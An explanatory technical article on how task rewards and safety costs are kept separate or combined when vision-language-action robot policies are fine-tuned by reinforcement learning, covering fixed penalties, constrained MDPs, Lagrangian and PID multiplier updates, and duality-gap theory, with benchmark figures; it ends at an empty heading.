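# Separating safety and task objectives when fine-tuning robot policies: methods, benefits and trade-offs

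## Robot policies, rewards and safety costs

A robot policy is a trained model that turns what a robot senses, and often an instruction in words, into actions. Developers usually train it on recorded demonstrations, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning: the robot, usually a simulated one, attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Finishing a task and avoiding damage are separate aims. A policy rewarded only for finishing tasks may hit and break things, while one penalised too heavily for collisions may stop attempting the tasks. Decoupling keeps the task and safety objectives separate at one or more points in training so that neither overwhelms the other. Research on decoupling for large robot policies is new, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from simulation.

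### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a model already trained on images and text from the web. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a VLA. A visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder outputs motor commands. The policy is a probability distribution, π(a_t | o_≤t, l), over the robot's action a at time t, given its observations o up to that time and the instruction l.

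After the web training comes a stage of behaviour cloning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Human operators or scripts produce demonstrations, and training raises the probability of whatever action the demonstrator took, by minimising

L = −E[ Σ_t log π(a_t | o_≤t, l) ].

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) defines the objective more generally as the discrepancy between predicted and expert actions, measured in a way that depends on the model's design. Under either definition, the policy learns safe behavior only to the extent that the demonstrators were careful. If an operator steers around a vase, for example, the demonstration includes the route but not the reason for it.

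Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for completing the task instead of training it to imitate an expert. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou et al., 2025) adds it as a third stage after two supervised ones, and the only training signal in that stage is whether the attempt succeeded. In one case, a model that had seen a single demonstration went from 4% success to 97% within 15 rounds of training. *π_RL* (2025) also uses a binary reward, giving 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) aims to maximise success rate. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study, RL4VLA, in which reinforcement learning reached about 94% success on familiar scenes against 78% for supervised training,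 and 75% against 55% on unfamiliar ones; a re-run produced similar figures. *SRPO* (2025) argues that a binary signal wastes the information in failed attempts, and instead gives partial credit for progress, though still only for progress on the task.

### What a success-only reward leaves out

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup, and a vase stands between the gripper and the cup. One attempt goes around the vase and another knocks it off the table. Both deliver the cup, so both receive a reward of 1, and reinforcement learning does not favor either. It may even lead the policy away from the demonstrators' careful route. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports shorter movements after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, and suggests that the policy may find better strategies than the demonstrations contained. "Better"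 here means better for completing the task, and the shortest path to the cup may knock over the vase.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured unsafe behaviour that success rates don't capture. They ran existing policies on unmodified standard simulated tasks and checked each attempt against eight kinds of safety rule, including limits on contact force (200 newtons) and on how far an uninvolved object could be moved (5 millimetres). On the tabletop tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their attempts but broke a rule in 18–28% of them. In the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of successful attempts contained a violation, depending on the policy. Five of the kitchen policies, tested on the same starting conditions, had success rates ranging from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their share of violation-free attempts varied only between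 48.9% and 52.0%.

Reinforcement learning on success alone did not visibly help either. The policy trained with Tan and colleagues' method scored 97.1% for success and 78.2% for safety on LIBERO, against 97.8% and 80.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a supervised policy. The gap is small and comparing released models is not a controlled test, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning made things worse. Fan and colleagues took the safety thresholds from standards and hardware limits, not from measured damage to particular objects. Stricter or looser thresholds would shift every rate, though the ranking of policies mostly held under moderate changes.

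### Reward, cost and the learning step

The obvious remedy is to add a second training signal, so that the reward covers progress on the task or its completion and the cost covers safety violations. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first of the VLA methods to train at length on such a cost, assigns a cost of 1 at the step where the robot breaks a rule and 0 at every other step. If a violation unfolds over several steps, as when a grasp disturbs a cluster of fragile objects, it assigns the cost of 1 at the last step of the violation.

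Training works with expected totals over an attempt:

J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] and J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ].

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later events count for less.

To raise J_r, training needs to know which actions deserve the credit. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it did than the policy's average from that situation. A critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward or future cost, supplies the average for comparison. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters:

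∇J_r = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | o_≤t, l) ].

Training makes an action more likely when its advantage A_t is positive and less likely when it is negative. For cost the sign reverses, because a positive cost advantage means more damage than usual. Reaching straight across the table, for example, can have a positive reward advantage because the cup arrives sooner, and a positive cost advantage because a crash is more likely. The two advantages then push the same parameters in opposite directions.

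Most of these updates use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips each update to remove the benefit of moving an action's probability far from its old value in one update, and it usually relies on a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, commonly divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in the group delivers the cup, a success-only reward makes all the advantages zero, including those of the attempts that broke the vase.

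### A budget for expected cost

The standard way to state the combined problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

The number b is the cost budget. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within this budget. Zhang and colleagues give the general form, which has several kinds of cost and a budget for each. The usual way to solve the problem is with a multiplier, a penalty weight that is raised during training when cost is over budget and lowered when it is under.

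J_c is an average over attempts, so policies that behave very differently can meet the same budget. Ignoring the discount, a policy that collides twice in every attempt exactly meets a budget of 2 collisions per attempt. So does a policy that has no collisions in 95 attempts out of 100 and 40 in each of the other five. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticize the approach mainly because the constraint holds in expectation and gives no assurance about a single run. Only a budget of zero would give that assurance, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if no attempt incurs any. Any positive budget permits some violations, and the formula does not restrict how they cluster.

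Discounting loosens the bound further, at least in theory. SafeVLA's training settings use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start, and attempts can run to 600 steps.

### When the two aims conflict and when they agree

The cup and vase example shows how reward and safety cost can conflict. The detour around the vase takes longer, so the attempt may run out of time, and a policy strongly trained to avoid contact may never reach for the cup at all. But a collision can also ruin the task, for example if the vase topples onto the cup or the gripper jams against the vase. In those cases, the careful route is better for both reward and safety cost.

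Competence and safety overlap to a degree, but they appear to conflict on some tasks. Across 18,000 simulated attempts, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of the failures and 22% of the successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark, reports that weaker models fail more dangerously, not more cautiously. Neither result shows which way the causation runs, and a cluttered scene could cause both failures and collisions. To look for conflict, Fan and colleagues examined the 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete. On 26 of them, even the best-behaved policy sometimes succeeded unsafely. In one of these tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. They caution that this does not prove the violation unavoidable, and the rule may not suit the task.

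A training method has to handle situations where safety reduces task performance and situations where a collision would also make the robot fail the task, sometimes within a single attempt. A method designed as if safety always reduces performance will handle the second kind incorrectly.

### Four points of separation, and a result to measure

Training uses several stages to turn an event in the world into a change in the policy, and the safety and task objectives can merge at any of them.

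Fine-tuning can combine safety and task objectives in four places: the signals, the estimates, the updates and the parameters. If the training code subtracts a penalty for a broken vase from the reward for delivering a cup, a score of 0.5 might mean a delivery with damage or half a delivery without any, and no later step can recover which. Recording cost separately from reward avoids this. The estimates include the critics, the advantages, and the scaling that brings them to a common size. Even with separate signals, training can combine the objectives at this point, before it has worked out what each signal implies. When updating the policy, a method may add the two gradients together, alter them where they conflict, or apply only one of them depending on the robot's situation, as ShieldVLA does. Finally, a single network can learn both objectives, or a separate policy or filter can hold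 the safety behaviour so that further task training will not overwrite it.

A method that separates safety and task objectives in one part of training may combine them in another. SafeVLA keeps separate reward and cost signals and computes an advantage for each, then combines them in one weighted loss that updates a single policy.

None of the four guarantees anything about how the trained robot behaves. A policy is behaviourally independent if how safely it acts does not depend on whether it succeeds. Researchers use "decoupled" for both this property and separation during training. Zhang and colleagues use it for the weak link they found between cost and success after training, while Tayal and Nambi use it for the training objective. A policy whose training was fully separated could still move erratically whenever it loses sight of the cup. The simplest check is to compare violation rates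 in successful and failed attempts. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark these were 22% and 58% respectively, so the policies were far from independent.

A robot can also pass the independence test and still be unsafe. For example, it passes perfectly if it breaks the vase in half of the attempts where it brings the cup and in half of the attempts where it doesn't.

### What the metrics count

Every attempt at the cup ends in one of four ways, and the common rates differ in which of them they count.

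| Outcome | Success rate | Safe success rate | Safety rate | Unsafe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup delivered, vase intact | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cup delivered, vase broken | yes | no | no | yes |
| No cup, vase intact | no | no | yes | no |
| No cup, vase broken | no | no | no | no |

All four measures are percentages of all attempts, and they can rank the same two policies differently. OpenVLA-7B, an older model, had the lowest unsafe-success rate of the eighteen policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO, 10.8%, partly because it succeeded in only 69.4% of attempts. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts and unsafely in 24.0%. Subtracting unsafe successes from all successes gives safe success rates of 58.6% for OpenVLA-7B and 70.2% for GR00T-N1.7, so the newer model looks better. But its safety rate is lower, at 72.0% against 77.4%. A buyer who cares mainly about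 avoiding damage would therefore choose OpenVLA-7B, even though it completes fewer tasks safely.

Cumulative cost is the total of violations in an attempt, and papers usually report its average over attempts. Unlike the rates, it distinguishes an attempt with one collision from an attempt with forty. It distinguishes a light collision from a hard one only if the cost increases with severity, which it does not in SafeVLA. A robot that never moves also has a low cumulative cost, so the figure means little without a success rate.

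Papers define "success rate" differently. In the SafeVLA paper, Zhang and colleagues count any completed task as a success and plot the safety costs of successful attempts separately. In the ShieldVLA paper, Tayal and Nambi count an attempt as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation, so their figure is a safe success rate. Both teams use Safety-CHORES, a simulated household benchmark. On its navigation task, SafeVLA scores 0.865 in its own paper and 0.59 in the ShieldVLA paper, while its average cumulative cost is almost the same in both, at 1.854 and 1.82. This suggests that the definition accounts for much of the drop in success rate, though the second team ran its own training and evaluation, and other differences may contribute. ShieldVLA's score of 0.68 on this task should therefore be compared with SafeVLA's 0.59, since comparing it with 0.865 would wrongly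 suggest a loss of performance.

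## What goes wrong with a fixed safety penalty

The simplest way to train for both task and safety is a fixed penalty. The developer picks a constant weight w before training and subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step:

r̃_t = r_t − w·c_t.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with the task reward alone, using one critic and one advantage. Robotics papers often call this reward shaping.

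The policy's expected score over a whole attempt is J_r − w·J_c, so w sets how much damage a success can offset. If a delivered cup is worth 1 point and w is 0.1, ten violations cancel out one delivery. The policy can break things and still score well if w is too low, and it may stop attempting the task if w is too high.

*SafeDojo* (2026) gives a rough idea of what happens at the two extremes, with no safety cost or no task signal. The method trains a VLA inside a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's camera would show, and estimates reward and cost separately from those predictions. On one simulated task, moving a bowl to a plate with an obstacle nearby, the full method completed 48% of attempts without a collision. That fell to 38% without the cost estimate and to 3% without the task signal. Removing the task signal also increased the average length of an attempt from 203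 steps to 298.

### Units, tasks and stages of training

The effect of a given w depends on the units of the reward and the cost. SafeVLA counts cost by the step, so a robot that presses for 20 steps against something that could damage it incurs a cost of 20. If the robot took twice as many steps per second, the same contact would incur a cost of 40, and the developer would have to halve w to get the same behaviour. If the reward for a success were 10 points instead of 1, w would have to be ten times as large.

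Discounting also makes the effect of a fixed penalty depend on the length of the task. If the reward arrives only on completion, SafeVLA's discount factor makes a success at step 300 worth about a twelfth of one at step 50. The penalty for a collision in the first few steps is barely discounted, so relative to the reward for success, it is about twelve times as large on the longer task.

Some tasks also involve far more contact than others, even with the same robot and safety rules. FLaRe, the reward-only baseline that Zhang and colleagues compared with SafeVLA, averaged a cost of 7.1 when picking up an object in front of it and 43.4 when it first had to find the object in another room. If w = 0.03 and a success is worth 1, the penalty on the pick-up task removes 0.21 from a success rate of 0.912, and the policy still scores well above zero. On the fetch task, the penalty is 1.30 and the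 success rate only 0.605, so a robot that never moved would score higher.

The right weight also shifts during training, because costs usually fall as the policy improves. SPOC-DINOv2, a demonstration-trained policy from the family that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, succeeded in 14% of fetch attempts at an average cost of 13.97. At w = 0.03 it scores −0.28, so learning to stand still would raise its score. If training got past this stage and reached 80% success with two violations per attempt, eliminating both violations would add only 0.06 to the score, as much as six more successes in a hundred attempts. Removing those last violations would require a larger w, but using it from the start would have given standing still an even larger advantage.

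### A policy that no weight selects

Even a developer who could try every possible weight might not get the policy they want. Suppose training could end in any of three policies, with these success rates and average costs:

| Policy | Success | Cost | Score at w = 0.02 | Score at w = 0.03 | Score at w = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
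| C | 0.60 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

B scores at least as well as A only if 0.70 − 5w ≥ 0.90 − 10w, which requires w ≥ 0.04. It scores at least as well as C only if 0.70 − 5w ≥ 0.60 − w, which requires w ≤ 0.025. No weight satisfies both, so as w rises, the best score passes directly from A to C at w ≈ 0.033. Someone tuning the weight by hand would see a tiny increase near that value cut success from 90% to 60% and cost from 10 to 1. A cost budget of 5, by contrast, makes B the best of the three, though a training method would still have to find it.

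If only averages matter, B is a poor choice and excluding it is right, because B lies below the straight line from A to C on a plot of success against violations. A robot that followed A in four attempts out of nine and C in the other five would average 5 violations, the same as B, and succeed 73% of the time. But it would have about ten violations in each of the four attempts that followed A, and a household that can tolerate five may not tolerate ten. Training with a fixed penalty may also settle on A or C instead of a mixture.

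### The fixed-penalty baseline in the SafeVLA experiments

Zhang and colleagues also trained FLaRe-RS, a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty. Both versions started from the same demonstration-trained model. They tested each policy on roughly 170 to 200 attempts per task, in simulated houses not used in its training. An earlier version of their paper splits the total cost into robot cost, which counts collisions that could damage the robot, and object cost, which counts objects that the robot shifted or turned too far.

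| Task | Training | Success | Total cost | Robot cost | Object cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | FLaRe (reward only) | 0.822 | 12.356 | 12.021 | 0.335 |
| Navigation | FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.75 | 4.755 | 4.42 | 0.335 |
| Pick-up | FLaRe (reward only) | 0.912 | 7.076 | 5.526 | 1.55 |
| Pick-up | FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.918 | 7.496 | 7.216 | 0.28 |
| Fetch | FLaRe (reward only) | 0.605 | 43.364 | 41.407 | 1.957 |
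| Fetch | FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.45 | 18.19 | 16.16 | 2.03 |

On navigation and fetch, the penalty cut total cost by about 60% but also reduced success. On fetch, success fell by about a quarter relative to FLaRe. The 7-point drop on navigation is less certain, because two equally good policies could occasionally differ by that much over 200 attempts.

On pick-up, success hardly changed and total cost rose slightly. Object cost fell by more than 80% while robot cost rose by about 30%, so the robot disturbed fewer objects but had more collisions that could damage it. On the other two tasks, the whole reduction in total cost came from robot cost. For FLaRe on fetch, robot cost was about 21 times object cost, so a penalty on their sum mostly penalizes damage to the robot. One safety cost can therefore dominate another, just as the safety penalty and the task reward can dominate each other.

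The pick-up result does not look like a simple trade of success for safety. With a weight of 1 and a success worth 1 point, FLaRe-RS would score −6.58 on the penalised objective it was trained on, worse than the −6.16 of FLaRe, which was trained without the penalty. The weight might have hampered learning, but the two policies differ by less than half a violation per attempt, and a few very bad attempts could account for that gap.

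The fixed penalty in FLaRe-RS may not have been tuned. The appendix lists training settings for FLaRe-RS but not the penalty's weight. The earlier version of the paper gives the weight as 1 and does not mention trying others. According to that version, SafeVLA's cost budget for each task was 20% of the cost FLaRe had reached by the end of training. So FLaRe-RS used one weight on three tasks whose costs differed sixfold, while SafeVLA had a target fitted to each. SafeVLA did better on all three, but a fixed penalty tuned separately for each task might have narrowed the gap.

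A weight of 1 also seems very high compared with the weights in the three-policy example. If a success were worth 1 point, every score in the table would be negative, and a robot that stood still would score higher than all of them. Yet FLaRe-RS completed 75% of its navigation tasks. Either a success earned considerably more than 1 point, or training never moved the policy far enough from the demonstrated behaviour to reach the higher-scoring option of standing still.

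### One ranking for every aim

A method can merge the objectives without writing r − w·c explicitly. *GRAPE* (2024), an early method for aligning VLAs with chosen goals, merges them by ranking whole attempts. It uses a vision-language model to divide a task into stages, such as grasping a cup and then carrying it, and to mark the important points in space for each stage. The vision-language model then generates a cost function for each stage based on the user's goals. For safety, this function can penalise passing too close to an obstacle.

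The robot policy makes a batch of attempts, and *GRAPE* ranks them by combining each attempt's stage costs, a score derived from the policy itself, and whether the task succeeded. Training then makes the higher-ranked attempts more likely relative to the lower-ranked ones, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

*GRAPE*'s stage costs are more detailed than a count of collisions, and a user can change the goals without designing a new reward by hand. But an attempt that delivers the cup and breaks the vase still has to be ranked above or below one that does neither. If it is ranked above, training favours the entire attempt, including the movement that broke the vase. Zhang and colleagues place *GRAPE* among methods that mainly improve task performance and do not enforce an explicit safety constraint.

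### When a fixed penalty is good enough

Fixed penalties have the advantage of working with any reinforcement learning algorithm, without a second critic, a cost budget or a rule for changing the weight. The objective also stays the same throughout training, which makes failures easier to diagnose. When a run with an adjustable weight goes wrong, the cause may be the policy, the weight or the interaction between them.

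In some applications, a fixed penalty states the problem correctly. A warehouse operator may know what a dropped parcel costs and what a delivered one earns. Maximising expected earnings minus expected damage then requires a single constant weight, and the operator has no reason to want policy B if another policy is expected to earn more after damage. This reasoning is harder to apply to injuries, or to any other harm that people would not accept in exchange for money.

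*SafeDojo* provides the most direct comparison of constant and adjustable weights, on the same bowl task. With an adjustable weight that started at 0.3, the policy succeeded in 60% of attempts and succeeded safely in 48%. With a constant weight, it succeeded in 68% and succeeded safely in 46%. The two-point difference in safe success on a single task could easily be chance, so the result gives little reason to prefer either. The constant-weight version still scaled reward and cost separately before combining them, so the comparison tests only the effect of changing the weight during training. It does not test the full fixed-penalty method, which merges the two signals at the start.

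On the same task, results depended heavily on the starting weight, even when the weight was adjusted during training. Starting at 0.1 gave 38% safe success, 0.2 gave 58% and 0.6 gave 26%. Ordinary success followed the same pattern, at 46%, 74% and 36%. Raising the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improved both measures, perhaps because collisions on this task also cause failures. *SafeDojo* attributes the sensitivity partly to short training runs of 20 to 100 policy updates, which leave little time to correct a bad starting weight. If the weight is constant, a bad choice stays in place for the whole run.

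Finding a good fixed weight usually means training a new policy for each candidate. Zhang and colleagues trained for 15 million steps on each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million on fetch, using eight high-end graphics processors. Trying five weights on each task would take 275 million steps instead of 55 million. That may be practical for a robot that does one job in a fixed setting, but a VLA meant to follow many instructions in many homes would need either a separate weight for each kind of task or a single compromise that is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

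## A safety budget with an adjustable penalty

With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess how many reward points to subtract for each violation. The Lagrangian method lets the developer set a safety budget instead, such as two violations per attempt, and adjusts the penalty weight, the multiplier λ, during training. SafeVLA trains its policy this way.

### From the constraint to the update rule

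The method takes the CMDP's constraint, J_c(π) ≤ b, and moves it into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If it is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J_r. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

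Training works in the opposite order, first improving the policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. For a given λ, λb is constant, so the best policy maximises J_r − λJ_c, which is the fixed-penalty objective with λ in place of w. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − b), so the opponent raises λ when cost is over budget and lowers it when cost is under.

Each round of training then has four steps:

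1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, and the training code records reward and cost separately.
2. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. From these come a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each action.
3. The policy update uses A_r − λA_c as its advantage.
4. The multiplier becomes λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured cost − b)), where α is a step size.

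Some implementations update the multiplier λ before the policy. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that they use two critics because λ can change quickly. A single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after every change, whereas training can recombine separate estimates using the new λ. Stooke et al. also compare the budget with the undiscounted cost of the whole attempt, so a late collision counts in full when training adjusts λ.

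### Why the penalty lags behind the damage

Take a starting multiplier of 1, a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 2 violations per attempt. Suppose the policy improves over four rounds:

| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.475 |

By round 4 the robot is within its budget, but λ is still close to its peak. If cost stayed at 1.5, λ would need another 19 rounds to get back to 1. Until then, the update gives safety more weight than it did at the start, when the robot was averaging eight violations. Training may push cost well below the budget and reduce task performance. Eventually λ falls far enough for the task reward to outweigh the penalty. The robot then goes back to quicker, riskier routes, cost exceeds the budget, and λ rises again.

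The rule can also raise λ much faster than it can lower it. Cost cannot go below zero, so λ can fall by at most αb per round, which is 0.1 in this example. One bad round with 42 violations per attempt would raise λ by 2, and reversing that increase would take 20 rounds even if the robot touched nothing during them. With a budget of zero, the strictest constraint, λ can never fall.

λ is a running total of past errors, so its update is a form of what control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues show a simulated run in which cost and λ oscillate throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. This offset is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. It arises because λ peaks at about the moment when cost returns to the budget, as the table shows.

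They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr of a continuous version of the method, which minimises a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. Combining the equations for x and λ gives

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate first. Neural-network training does not guarantee that A is positive definite.

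### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for jobs such as holding a temperature steady:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. Each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

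The proportional term makes the penalty respond to the robot's current behavior. Setting K_I = 0.05 and starting I at 20 reproduces the worked example. Adding K_P = 0.1 changes the four values of λ to 1.9, 1.75, 1.6 and 1.425. The penalty is now strongest in round 1, when the robot does the most damage, and by round 4 it is lower than under the ordinary update. In a real run, the stronger early penalty would also change the costs. The derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can increase λ before the robot reaches its budget. The integral term is still needed because the other two are zero when cost stays at the budget, and some penalty is usually needed to keep it there.

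They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots ranging from a simple point to a 12-jointed walker reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillation. In the four environments where they varied K_I widely, it also reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1. In one example, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

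Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, the two had the same task scores. The average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of attempts had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without.

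Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a simulated racing car with a cost budget of 25. Final training cost averaged 22.8 with PID and 20.9 with an ordinary multiplier under similar settings. A second setup using the ordinary multiplier, with a different starting multiplier, random seeds and number of policy updates per round, averaged 55.8. Each average comes from only two or three runs, and no car completed a stage of the course. Still, changing these routine settings seems to have mattered more than choosing between PID and the ordinary multiplier.

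### Step sizes and scaling

PID adds constants to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, and developers often try changing the step size first. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, warns that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. Stooke and colleagues, however, found that as they raised the step size, the oscillations in cost became smaller and faster and finally disappeared, but task reward fell. At the high setting, the multiplier jumped between extremes from round to round, which made it hard for the policy to learn the task steadily. The cost curve can therefore look smooth while the safety and task objectives alternately dominate training, so developers need to plot λ as well.

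Theory supports updating the multiplier slowly. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a convergence proof in which the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. This gives the critics time to evaluate the current policy and the policy time to adapt to the current penalty. However, Stooke and colleagues note that the policy may go through many unsafe versions before the penalty takes full effect. This is a bigger problem on a real robot than in a simulator.

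Software may not apply the step size in the formula. Tetteh and Fleming's code updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Two of their driving runs exceeded the budget by 45 and 150 in the first round, yet λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. At that learning rate, λ never changed by more than 0.046 in a round, so it could rise by at most 2.3 over 50 rounds. Adam prevents one very bad round from producing a very large penalty, but it also makes λ respond weakly to how far the robot exceeds the budget.

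A large λ also makes the whole policy update large, which can destabilise learning. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. The weights on reward and cost become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. This stabilises training by keeping the update a reasonable size, but safety can still dominate. At λ = 1.5 the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, while at λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99, so the task has almost no influence on the update.

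Another variant scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives them equal influence. Multiplying all rewards by 10 or by 0.1 barely changed learning with this scaling, but changed it greatly without it. The scaling removes much of the dependence on units that makes a fixed penalty hard to set.

Another remedy replaces the running total with a weighted average of past errors, so old violations count for less over time. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) takes this approach because the total grows rapidly when the budget is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, a likely situation for a robot fine-tuned from demonstrations. However, once the robot settles exactly at its budget, the average error falls to zero and so does the penalty. A policy that needs a penalty to stay safe would therefore have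 to remain slightly over budget to keep it.

### Multiplier stability in recent work

Researchers are still working on oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The paper reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

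*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines methods in which a neural network outputs a different λ for each state. A robot could then face a high penalty beside a vase and a low one in an empty corridor. According to the paper, such networks make oscillation worse. They can spread the penalty from a hazard to safe places nearby, and as the policy changes and visits different states, they can lose penalties that are still needed. To stabilise training, the paper proposes an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty for violations.

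In two recent papers, λ peaked early and then declined, as in the worked example. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) used a multiplier on a physical robot to balance task reward against imitation, not safety. It rose quickly above 1 and later settled around 0.3. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a safety multiplier from episode to episode in simulated navigation and running tasks. Averaged over three training runs, λ peaked at 25–46% of its upper limit, usually within three episodes, and then fell slowly. The averaging could hide oscillation in individual runs. Choosing the upper limit took a sweep over eight fixed multipliers, so the adjustable penalty did not eliminate the search for a good weight.

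A multiplier can't fix a poor estimate of which actions caused the damage. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) studied a simulated hybrid vehicle whose battery had to end a 3,605-step trip near a target charge. PPO with a multiplier averaged 27.4% sustained feasibility, their measure of how reliably training keeps meeting the constraint. Their method, which combines a multiplier with a ranking of whole attempts by whether they met the target, averaged 75.4%. Collisions give feedback sooner than a check at the end of a trip, but a safety violation that appears long after the mistake is also hard to trace to the action that caused it.

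### Zero duality gap and its conditions

Even a steady multiplier is useful only if some value of λ corresponds to the best policy within budget. Because training fixes λ before optimising the policy, the theory guarantees only an upper limit on how well any policy within budget can perform. The duality gap is the difference between this limit and the best performance such a policy can achieve.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if the reward and cost at each step are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. The second requirement, called Slater's condition, rules out a budget of zero because no policy can have a negative cost.

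The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third whose discounted visits to states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, so its expected reward and cost are averaged in the same way. If one policy meets a budget of 1 and another meets a budget of 10, mixing them gives a policy for every budget in between. A plot of the best achievable reward against the budget therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, which closes the gap.

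The result applies to the set of all possible policies. For a neural network, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by

(R + λ*C) · ε/(1 − γ),

where R and C are the largest reward and cost possible in one step, λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget, and ε measures how closely the network can match any given policy. The bound shrinks to zero as the network becomes more flexible, but it can be loose. With R = C = 1, λ* = 1.5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 2.5, which is more than the whole reward of 1 for completing a task. They also note that most networks in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a policy cannot favour passing a vase on the left or the right while avoiding the middle.

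The proof that training converges also requires reinforcement learning to find a close-to-optimal policy for every λ. In a small grid world with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, the gap shrank to zero when the reinforcement learning problem was solved exactly in each round. With a single policy-gradient step per round, which is closer to normal practice, the gap shrank more slowly and was expected only to get close to zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

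The zero-gap result can also fail if the budget has to hold in several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transition probabilities, where the gap is positive and disappears only when the uncertainty is removed. A developer who wants a budget to hold both in the simulator and on a real robot faces a similar problem.

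### Reaching the right mix

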